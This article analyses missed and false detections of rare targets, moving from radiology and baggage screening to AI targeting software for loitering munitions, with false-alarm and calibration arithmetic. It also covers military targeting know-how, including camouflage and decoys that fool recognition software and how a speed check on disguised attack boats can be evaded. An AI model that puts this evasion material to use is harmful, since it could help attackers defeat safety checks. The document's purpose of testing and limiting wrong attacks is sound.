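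## Rare targets in radiology and baggage screening

Radiologists and airport screeners look for things that are rarely there. About three in 1,000 women who attend breast screening have breast cancer, and a baggage screener can work for years without seeing a real bomb. Researchers have measured how many targets these professionals miss, and hospitals, airports and schools now use software for the same searches.

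### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) compared how often radiologists missed the same breast cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays) with fictitious names into the routine work of an urban hospital. Fifty showed cancer, and the other fifty came from women with no sign of cancer for at least two years. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising it as a test. The extra cases raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

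| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

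The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and flagging a healthy woman's mammogram would not get her called back. That alone could have made them readier to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They add that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

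The false alarms suggest that something besides a stricter threshold was involved. The laboratory figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.8. With that d′, a threshold strict enough to miss 30% of the cancers would flag about 10% of the healthy women, but the radiologists flagged 20% in the clinic. There were only 50 healthy cases, so chance could explain part of the gap. Interruptions and other features of routine work may also make it harder to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

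The radiologists' threshold also moved far less than the likelihood-ratio rule would require of someone who weighed the two errors the same way in the clinic and the laboratory. Their threshold in the clinic, where prevalence was 0.3%, would be the best one if missing a cancer were about 270 times as bad as flagging a healthy woman, while their threshold in the laboratory would be the best one if it were only 1.7 times as bad.

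Cytologists, who examine cells under a microscope, have taken a test that varied the prevalence of abnormal cells without also changing the setting from clinic to laboratory. In Boston, a group examining cervical screening images missed 17% of the abnormal ones when half of the images were abnormal, and 30% when only 2% or 5% were. In South Wales, a second group with different images missed 27% at the high prevalence and 42% at the low. These increases were about as large as the radiologists', which makes it more likely that rarity was a large part of the cause in the clinic too.

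In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported a test of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners were told whether each answer was right. They found a larger share of the threats in that block. They also did better in a final block of rare threats than in the first three. The fourth block seems to have helped, although the experiment could not separate the effect of prevalence from that of feedback.

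*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a much higher miss rate for baggage screeners, 95%. The figure comes from 2015 news reports that undercover testers had got banned items past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers were trying to hide the items, sometimes on their bodies, and nobody repeated the test with common threats, so the figure can't be used to tell how many of the misses were due to rarity.

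### Contrary results

In a 2003 study, Gur and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays with prevalences between 2% and 28%. Prevalence made no significant difference to the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

This result is compatible with the extra misses that Evans and colleagues found, because the area under the curve, like d′, stays the same if a reader only demands more evidence before reporting a lesion. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that the readers' confidence ratings changed with prevalence in a way that fits a change of threshold.

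A result from Tokyo is harder to reconcile with the others. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) asked ten radiologists and a group of novices to search for three kinds of lesion in four sessions of 500 images each. The rarest kind appeared in 2% of the images and the most common in 40%. Novices missed all three about equally often, while radiologists missed the most common kind more than the others. The radiologists searched for rare and common lesions at the same time, so they never had long runs of images without lesions. They may also have relied on their knowledge from practice of which lesions are dangerous, which would have made the frequencies in the experiment matter less.

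Expectations can change behaviour even if the images stay the same. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest images twice. They told the radiologists to expect a different number of abnormal images each time, though the true number was always 15. Fanshawe reports that, in this experiment and a similar one, radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected nine abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. These experts searched for less time when they expected fewer targets, although laboratory evidence for earlier quitting is mixed.

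### Cancer software at real prevalence

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google AI system on past mammograms from 115,973 British women. The system flagged 54% of the women who turned out to have cancer within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. It also flagged 5.7% of the other women, compared with 4.8% for the reader. About 14% of the women the system flagged turned out to have cancer within that period, and the same was true for the reader.

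The hit rate depends heavily on which cancers count. At the same threshold, the software's hit rate rose from 54% to 91% when Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that the screening services had found at that visit. This definition leaves out the cancers that human readers had missed, which are probably the hardest to detect.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies and found an average hit rate of 73% with a false alarm probability of 7.6%. Similar software checks emergency head scans for bleeding in the brain. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) cites a hit rate of 92% and a false alarm probability of 4% for a product called VeriScout. The table applies Bayes' rule to these figures, first for a test set in which half the cases are targets and then for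 a prevalence closer to that of routine use.

| Software and target | Hit rate | False alarm probability | True share of alarms, half of cases are targets | True share of alarms, lower prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, any cancer within 39 months | 54% | 5.7% | 90% | 14% (at 1.7%) |
| Google, cancers found at that visit | 91% | 5.9% | 94% | 11% (at 0.76%) |
| Average of nine mammography studies | 73% | 7.6% | 91% | 7% (at 0.76%) |
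| VeriScout, bleeding in the brain | 92% | 4% | 96% | 55% (if 5% have a bleed) |

Ciurescu and colleagues found no sign that test sets enriched with extra cancers produced better ROC curves than test sets of consecutive patients. The curves differed greatly between studies, and neither the type of test set nor the year of publication explained the differences. The researchers conclude that a new screening service can't rely on the average across studies and has to test the software on its own patients.

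Kelly and colleagues ran cancer-detection software on the mammograms of 9,266 women at 12 sites in London, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set its threshold using older data, and the threshold was too low. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Over the whole trial, it flagged about 940 women. Screening found cancer in 73 women, so even if the software had flagged all of them, fewer than 8% of its alarms would have been for cancers found by screening.

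The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 in both the old data and the London trial, so the software still ranked the women about as well as before. But the distribution of scores had changed, so the old threshold flagged more healthy women. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to differences between mammograms from 2016 and from 2023. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of the women examined on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor, so newer scanners may be part of the reason.

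The researchers could correct the threshold quickly because they only had to count alarms, which doesn't require knowing who has cancer. A change in the hit rate would have taken much longer to notice, because the first period of the trial probably included only about 30 women with cancer, too few to show whether the software was missing a few per cent more.

The largest study of routine use comes from Germany, where radiologists screened 463,094 women, some with AI support and some without. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without. The study was not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for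 known differences between the groups. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that differences between groups could account for part of the gain in studies of this kind. They put more weight on MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of cancers found by 29% and reduced the amount of reading by 44%.

### Bleeding in the brain

Bleeding in the brain is far more common among emergency patients than cancer among women at screening, so a larger share of bleeding alarms are true. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) estimates that 50% to 61% of alarms are true in unselected emergency patients. The share is higher in groups such as patients with head injuries, of whom more than a third may have a bleed. With VeriScout's figures, about 93% of alarms would be true if 36% of patients had a bleed.

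Hospitals can use software with so many false alarms because they mainly use it to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first. After a false alarm, the radiologist reads a normal scan a little early and another patient waits a little longer. In a typical emergency department, more than 98% of patients without an alarm have no bleed, so their scans can usually wait.

Researchers increasingly test such software on consecutive patients, which keeps the prevalence realistic. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used 4,027 consecutive head scans from a Swedish hospital. To estimate what radiologists and software could achieve together, the study counted a bleed as found if either had reported it, and assumed that radiologists would perfectly separate the software's true alarms from its false ones. The result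 is an upper limit, because people can accept false alarms, as airport screeners did in the experiment by Huegli and colleagues. A consecutive sample can also leave out difficult cases. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), for example, excluded scans spoiled by patient movement.

### Bombs, guns and a snack packet

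Real bombs are much rarer in baggage than cancers are in people screened for them. If one bag in ten million contained a bomb, only about one in 900,000 alarms from the explosives detector that Huegli and colleagues simulated would be for a bag with a bomb in it.

Airports use such detectors because some threats are hard for a person to see. An explosive without a battery, trigger or detonator often looks like a harmless lump of organic material on X-ray. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, reports that reliable detectors help screeners who do badly on their own find more explosives. CASRA also found a cry-wolf effect, in which screeners disregard alarms after too many false ones, and recommends giving them clear instructions if fewer than half of the flagged bags contain explosives. The share is always far lower at a real checkpoint. Screeners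 who acted only on alarms they believed would clear almost every flagged bag, so an airport has to require a search whatever the screener thinks.

In the summer of 2024, New York police tested AI gun scanners at 20 subway stations. They reported 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 9% of the alarms were true if all 12 knives count, but the police did not say whether those knives were illegal to carry. The trial could not show how well the scanners detect guns because, as far as anyone knows, no scanned passenger was carrying one.

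Other systems look for guns in security camera video. On 20 October 2025, software made by the American company Omnilert mistook a student's crumpled Doritos packet for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and raised an alarm. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal did not know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old student before they found the packet. Omnilert said the system had worked as intended because it had passed a possible threat to people to check.

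The human reviewers recognised the mistake, but this did not protect the student because the cancellation did not reach everyone who could act on the alarm. Even very good software will raise false alarms often if it monitors enough cameras. If a district had 5,000 cameras and each raised a false alarm once in ten years, its staff would have to cancel about 500 alarms a year, and each cancellation would have to reach everyone in time.

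### Living with false alarms

In breast screening, a first alarm leads only to another examination. The British services in the study by Kelly and colleagues used two readers, with a panel deciding some cases. They called back 4% of women, and about one in five of those had cancer. In Germany, fewer than 1% of the women screened had cancer, compared with 18% of those called back after a reading with AI support and about 65% of those who then had a biopsy. Each stage is more expensive and more unpleasant than the last, but far fewer healthy women reach it. Cazares recommended the same arrangement for cargo scanners.

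These extra stages have drawbacks. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) points out that a false recall can cause anxiety and make a woman less likely to attend her next screening. False alarms also add work for the people who resolve them. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second reader with software cut total reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by about 18%, but the panel had to review 60% more cases. Radiologists can also use software as an extra reader to recheck the scans of women whom two people have already cleared, but this adds alarms and is worthwhile only if missed cancers are the greater concern.

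Airports check their screeners' hit rates with threat image projection. A computer inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it in time, and then tells the screener the image was a test. The US Transportation Security Administration also assesses screeners through annual proficiency reviews and role players who try to carry banned items through checkpoints, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.

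Inserted images show how often a screener misses a threat, but they are less useful for measuring false alarms. If a screener reports a threat in an ordinary cabin bag, the computer can record the alarm but cannot determine whether the bag was harmless. Some systems for checked baggage solve this by also inserting images of whole bags known to be safe. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could audit radiologists with inserted cases too, since the radiologists in their study did not notice that cases had been inserted. They had to invent names and medical histories for the cases and keep the results out of the official records, which would be laborious to do routinely by hand.

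Inserted images might also lower a searcher's threshold by making targets seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this in a simulated breast screening task. People found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from harmless images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the bursts of common targets that helped the airport screeners as one of the few remedies that worked in the laboratory, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also produced more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable in a hospital or an airport, but an operator who confirms attacks should not train this way without measuring them.

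### When no second examination follows

A munition that attacks on its first alarm has none of these later stages. If surgeons operated on every woman whom the German radiologists called back, more than 80 of every 100 operations would be on healthy women. To avoid most of those operations, the radiologists would need a much stricter threshold, and they would miss most of the cancers. The Google software's results for cancers found at the same visit correspond to a d′ of about 2.9. If its scores still follow the bell curves at the high end, the software would find only about 28% of those cancers, instead of 91%, at a threshold where 90% of its alarms were true.

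The low thresholds of screening programmes would suit a drone only if a person or another sensor checked its alarms and could cancel an attack in time. The silent trial in London would be easier to copy. Engineers could mount a munition's sensor and software on a reusable drone, fly it over ordinary country for hundreds of hours and record every object it would have attacked. As in London, the number of alarms would soon reveal a threshold that was far too low, without anyone being hurt.

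## What tests of automatic target recognition show

For a waiting munition, the most useful test result would be the number of false alarms per hour over ordinary terrain, but published tests of recognition software usually don't report it. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers who work on radar images now mostly use accuracy and average precision. Neither measures how often the software would raise an alarm where there is no target.

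### How researchers score recognition software

Testers run the software on images whose contents they know and count its hits, misses and false alarms. *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024) lists three traditional measures: the probability of detecting a target, the probability of naming its type correctly, and the false alarm rate.

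The unit for false alarms depends on the sensor. Radar software divides its data into cells that each cover a short distance. In *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (2026), researchers rank the scores of cells that contain no target, set the threshold so that one score in 100,000 exceeds it, and measure the hit rate. Infrared researchers count falsely reported pixels per million, or false detections per frame, according to *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026).

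A low false-alarm rate per pixel can still produce many false alarms an hour. A thermal camera with 640 × 512 pixels and 25 frames a second records about 29 billion pixels an hour. One false pixel per million would mean about 29,500 false pixels an hour, or 2,900 false detections if each covered ten pixels. A single warm rock might cause hundreds of these detections, so testers also need to count separate objects.

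Newer detectors draw a box around each object and give it a label and a confidence score. Testers usually count a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough, for example if their shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, which is the positive predictive value on the test images. Recall is the hit rate. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over all levels of recall as the threshold falls, and a perfect detector scores 100%. AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't help in choosing the threshold.

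### Accuracy on a balanced test

In a balanced test set, half the objects are targets. The system in the earlier examples is 93% accurate on such a set. It is also 93% accurate where one object in 1,000 is a target, but almost all of its alarms there are false. Software that never reported a target would be 50% accurate in the first case and 99.9% accurate in the second.

Cazares nevertheless recommends balanced tests as a cheap way to measure the hit rate and false alarm probability. A test with one target per 1,000 objects would need 100,000 objects to include 100 targets. A programme manager can use the results of a balanced test to calculate the positive predictive value at the base rate expected in the field. The calculation is reliable only if the harmless objects in the test resemble those in the field, and if there are enough of them to measure a very small false alarm probability.

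Some well-known tests contain no harmless objects. MSTAR, a set of radar images released by the US military in the 1990s, covers ten types of military vehicle, and every standard test image shows one of them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern network that identified the right type in 99.1% of these images. The network can therefore tell the ten types apart under those conditions, but the test doesn't measure whether it would mistake a barn for a tank.

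### False alarms where there is no target

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. They tested four detectors that search for whatever a user names in words. The test included 4,400 forest images without people, most of which showed clothes, bags or other belongings on the ground. The table shows how many times each detector reported a person in those images with a score above 0.25, before and after extra training on forest images.

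| Detector | AP for people, before | False alarms, before | AP for people, after | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 57.8% | 1,467 | 64.3% | 301 |
| GLIP | 56.8% | 91,457 | 67.9% | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3% | 2,642 | 55.3% | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0% | 0 | 59.0% | 216 |

Before the extra training, the four detectors had nearly the same AP, but their false alarms ranged from none to about 21 per image. After the training, GLIP had the highest AP but still raised the most false alarms. OWLv2's count of zero does not by itself show that it distinguishes targets well, because a detector that rarely gives any object a score above 0.25 would also raise no false alarms at that threshold.

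In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) tested software that detects drones in thermal video. On footage similar to its training data, their main detector found 46% of the drones, and only 3% of its detections were false. That footage averages about one drone per frame, which implies about 14 false detections per 1,000 frames. If only one frame in 1,000 contained a drone and false detections stayed as frequent, about 97% of detections would be false.

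The share of detections that were false also varied with the background. It was 11% against buildings, partly because the software mistook aircraft for drones, and between 1% and 3% against water, sky, forest, mountains and general urban scenes. Some false alarms came from letters and numbers that the camera had printed on the image.

Radar engineers have long tried to keep false alarms steady by adjusting the threshold to the background. *Subspace-based Second-Order Detection Architectures for Radar Signals* (2026) shows that a fixed threshold does not keep the false alarm probability constant when the strength of clutter and jamming varies, and proposes choosing the threshold from estimates of both. This helps when background noise is stronger, but it can't prevent false alarms from a harmless vehicle with the same radar signature as a target.

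### New scenes, angles and camouflage

Shaya tested how much of the high MSTAR score came from the vehicles by blanking out the centre of each image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differed in ways the network could learn.

*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes a newer dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on the two simplest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes to 31%, so the network had learned features of the ground that reduced its accuracy elsewhere.

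Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. Networks trained at one angle were right 83% to 89% of the time at that angle, but their average accuracy fell to 58% at an angle 15° away and 26% at one 45° away. A circling munition may see the same vehicle from many angles as its height and distance change.

Ordinary cameras have similar problems. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle. Its mean AP, the average over vehicle types, was 87% on vehicles without camouflage and 57% on vehicles covered with foliage, netting or special camouflage material. Most of these vehicles were close and clearly visible, so the main difficulty was telling the types apart. Adding AI-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised mean AP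 on camouflaged vehicles to 70% without lowering it on the others. To use this method, engineers must know beforehand what the camouflage will look like.

A European defence project tested whether detection software made for civilian use works on military footage. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detectors on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. The best reached an average precision (AP) of about 30%, although the task was only to find people and vehicles, with tanks and family cars in the same category. The researchers conclude that developers still need military training data.

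Reports on systems in military use give fewer details. According to Air Force Times, the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These Pentagon figures are from 2024 or earlier, so they may be outdated, and they do not separate misses from false alarms. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

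### Disguises and decoys

None of these tests used purpose-built decoys. In January 2026, a Russian loitering munition hit a full-size model of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026). A strike like this is evidence about recognition software only if the software, rather than a person, chose the target.

The opposite trick is to make an attacker look harmless. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tests ways to detect uncrewed attack boats disguised as civilian vessels by checking whether each boat moves like the type it resembles. One check uses the boat's speed, and another uses how quickly it approaches the ship or installation under protection. The tests replayed attack runs at the typical speed of each type.

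| Disguise | Flagged by speed | Flagged by approach |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational boat (104 runs) | 96% | 99% |
| Fishing boat (8 runs) | 0 | 7 |
| Sailing boat (9 runs) | 0 | 9 |

The speed check missed every fishing and sailing disguise because those boats travelled below its cut-off. An attacker who knew the cut-off could evade the check by staying below it. The approach check did better, but its overall false alarm rate was 4.3%. If one vessel in 10,000 were hostile and 4.3% of harmless vessels set off an alarm, only about 0.2% of alarms would be true. Motion is still useful as a second source of evidence because a better paint job doesn't change how a boat moves.

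### Confidence and calibration

Karlson and colleagues describe the confidence score as a number between 0 and 1 intended to show how likely the predicted box is to contain a relevant target. A score of 0.9 is a probability only if nine in ten detections with that score are correct. Training does not guarantee this, because a network that fits its training examples almost perfectly can give scores close to 1 to new objects that it often gets wrong.

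The same score can mean different things in different detectors. At a threshold of 0.25, 3% of the detections made by Lenhard and colleagues' main drone detector were false. A smaller version of the same software, trained and tested on the same footage, found more of the drones, but 37% of its detections were false.

To measure calibration, testers sort detections into groups with similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share that were correct. A common summary is

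calibration error = sum over groups of (share of detections in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

Suppose 600 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 80% of them are correct, while the other 400 have an average score of 0.60 and 55% are correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error, which is their weighted average, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points. Engineers can fit a curve that converts each score into the share of detections with that score that were correct in the test.

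That curve may fail when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental program trained to find a single missile seen at a slant. On data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%. The figures are rough and come from a talk, but rounding would not explain a gap of 65 points.

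A change in the base rate is easier to handle. If targets and harmless objects look the same as before and only their proportions differ, a simple formula can correct the scores. If the objects, background or sensor have changed, engineers need new data to find out what the scores mean.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

A calibrated score already includes the base rate of the data used to calibrate it. Its odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds in that data. Dividing by those prior odds recovers the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the prior odds in the field gives the odds that apply there:

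odds in the field = odds from the score × (prior odds in the field / prior odds in training)

Suppose half of the training and calibration examples were targets, but only one object in 10,000 in the field is a target. The prior odds of a target are then 1 to 1 in the examples and 1 to 9,999 in the field. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 in the examples. In the field, the same score corresponds to odds of 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so the probability of a target is about 1%.

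| Score, if half of training examples were targets | Probability if 1 in 100 is a target | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 91% |

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the system should act only when the posterior probability that an object is a target is at least 0.91, which here requires a score of about 0.99999. Setting the score threshold itself to 0.91 would make the system act on objects with a 0.1% chance of being targets.

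### Scores very close to 1

In the table, a score of 0.9999 means a 50% chance of a target, and a score of 0.99999 means a 91% chance. Some software can't record a difference this small. The 16-bit number format that small computers often use to run networks faster has no values between about 0.9995 and 1, so both scores would round to 1. Engineers can avoid this by storing the logarithm of the odds, which is about 11.5 for a score of 0.99999.

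Establishing that the score is right is much harder. If it is calibrated, only one in 100,000 objects with a score of 0.99999 in a balanced test is harmless, and the standard MSTAR test, with 3,203 images in total, is too small to check this. The usual measure of calibration error would not reveal a problem either, because it would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points if one detection in 1,000 scored above 0.999 and every one of those were wrong.

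Labeling mistakes also limit what a test can show. Lenhard and colleagues found missing labels in public datasets, and boxes that barely touched the drone they were supposed to mark. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test can't confirm that any score means a detection is more than about 99.9% likely to be correct.

Rare lookalikes may matter most. If a lookalike is as common as the target, which here means one object in 10,000, an object that could be either has at most about a 50% chance of being a target, whatever its score. A network that was not trained on the lookalike may still give it a 0.99999 probability of being a target.

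Scores this high are therefore useful for ranking objects, but engineers should not treat them as probabilities. Counting false alarms on trial flights like those suggested earlier is a safer way to choose the threshold.

### How many hours a test needs

Suppose a system flies for n hours without a false alarm. By the earlier Poisson formula, the chance of this result is exp(−rn) if the true rate is r per hour. The chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one false alarm with a probability of more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

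95% upper bound on the false alarm rate = 3/n

To show that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, testers therefore need about 3,000 hours without a false alarm, or 333 nine-hour flights. One false alarm raises the total needed to about 4,700 hours, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A system that meets the requirement can still fail such a test. If it raises one false alarm per 2,000 hours, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of running for 3,000 hours without one. At one per 10,000 hours, the chance is 74%.

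OWLv2 raised no false alarms in 4,400 images. By the same rule, that result is consistent with a rate as high as about one in 1,500 images, or about 2.5 false alarms an hour at one image per second. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the images came from the same video sequences.

Less demanding requirements are practical to test. Suppose that one object in 10,000 is a target, the system finds half of the targets, and a commander wants 91% of all alarms to be true. The system can then raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless object in 200,000. To confirm this rate, testers would need to run the system on about 600,000 harmless objects without a false alarm. A system that inspects 11,100 objects an hour would take 54 hours to do this.

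These hours count only if they are representative of the conditions in which the system will be used. A drone that circles one valley for 3,000 hours keeps recording the same barns and tractors. A hundred drones could complete the test in 30 hours each, but they would all fly in the same season and perhaps the same weather. If the requirement must hold separately in desert, farmland and towns, each setting needs its own 3,000 hours.

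Recordings make testing cheaper, since engineers can run new versions of the software on data from old flights. But they can't use the same recordings both to tune the threshold and to prove that it works. Simulation is cheaper still, but it includes only the kinds of clutter that someone thought to simulate. To set a threshold with a false alarm probability of one in 10,000, *Subspace-based Second-Order Detection Architectures for Radar Signals* used a million simulated trials, enough to expect about 100 false alarms.

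### Letting the software answer "unknown"

Software can also abstain when an object is unfamiliar. The simplest method is to reject any object whose highest score is low. Other methods measure how far an object lies from the training examples, or compare several separately trained networks and abstain when their outputs disagree.

Without such an option, a network has to assign every image to a type it was trained on. Shaya tested this with 40 types of vehicle, 30 of which had training images at the test angle. The other ten had only images taken at an angle 45° away. The network identified 9% of the images of those ten types correctly and assigned almost 90% to one of the other 30. When none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle, its accuracy on the ten rose to 22%. The network had apparently learned to associate the test angle with the 30 types.

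Shaya warns that gaps in a library of reference images produce confident errors. But the results cover only the names assigned, not the confidence scores, so rejecting low scores might have caught some of the mistakes. Rejecting low scores would have helped little in the Air Force test, where the program was usually wrong but highly confident.

Because a radar's angle is always known, Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst if the nearest reference image for a possible vehicle type is from a very different angle. Nobody has tested this rule, but Shaya's results suggest where to set it. For vehicle types whose nearest training images were 15° from the test angle, the network still identified 69% of test images. At 30°, it identified 29%. The rule would not catch a vehicle of a type missing from the reference images if those images covered the angle it was seen from.

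Giving the software names for common harmless objects can also reduce false alarms. After GroundingDINO's extra training, Kim and colleagues had it search only for people, and it raised about 5,200 false alarms in the 4,400 images, nearly 80% of them on belongings. When they had it search for clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags as well, it raised about 300. The same change cut GLIP's false alarms to about a ninth and OmDet-Turbo's to about a third, but made no difference to OWLv2's. Adding these names can also make a detector miss people by labelling them as belongings.

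Abstaining has its own drawbacks when targets are rare. If software refers 1% of 100,000 objects to an analyst, the analyst has to examine 1,000 objects, though only 100 of the 100,000 are targets. A munition without an operator can only pass over what it doesn't recognise, which prevents some wrong attacks but adds misses. Abstaining also gives little protection against a good decoy, because a decoy is built to look familiar.

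### Opponents and places outside the test

Cheney and King's 2020 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, lists "infinite test spaces" among the obstacles to testing autonomous aircraft. Testers can sample only some combinations of terrain, weather, angle and traffic. The rule of three applies to new flights drawn from the same mix of conditions as the tests, but not to conditions the tests left out.

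Two of Lenhard and colleagues' detectors failed on unfamiliar footage filmed from another drone. One found almost no drones, and 98% of its few detections were false. The other found none and raised no false alarms, so an operator who saw only its output might have concluded that no drones were present.

An opponent can create such conditions on purpose. By July 2026, Russian forces had painted stripes on military trucks to confuse recognition software, according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. The Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones, precise missiles and weapons with automatic recognition increase the need for decoys that are merely good enough.

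A random sample of past conditions can't give the probability that an opponent will use a particular trick, because the opponent may choose it after learning what the software gets wrong. Testers can hire people to try to fool the system with paint, netting and decoys, and every success reveals a weakness. If they fail, that shows only that the tricks they tried did not work.

Civilians can also change the conditions unintentionally. If an army tests a munition for 3,000 hours over one country and then sends it to another with different lorries and farm machinery, the test no longer supports a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

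## Wrong targets in combat

In combat, no tester chooses the mix of harmless objects, real threats and faulty equipment that a system meets. Officials have investigated a few of the resulting mistakes in detail, most of them in air defence. An air defence crew resembles a munition waiting over a valley because it can watch harmless aircraft for weeks before an attacker appears.

The cases differ in how much control people had over the decision to attack. On the American cruisers *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg*, people read a machine's displays and chose to fire. In the Patriot missile batteries of 2003, software classified the targets and people supervised it. A Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 had no link to an operator.

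### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his superiors' comments.

Real attackers were rare. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through the regional control centre in one week that July. Iran's air force had made its last confirmed attack on a ship five months earlier. If that week was typical, about 38,000 flights had passed through since then.

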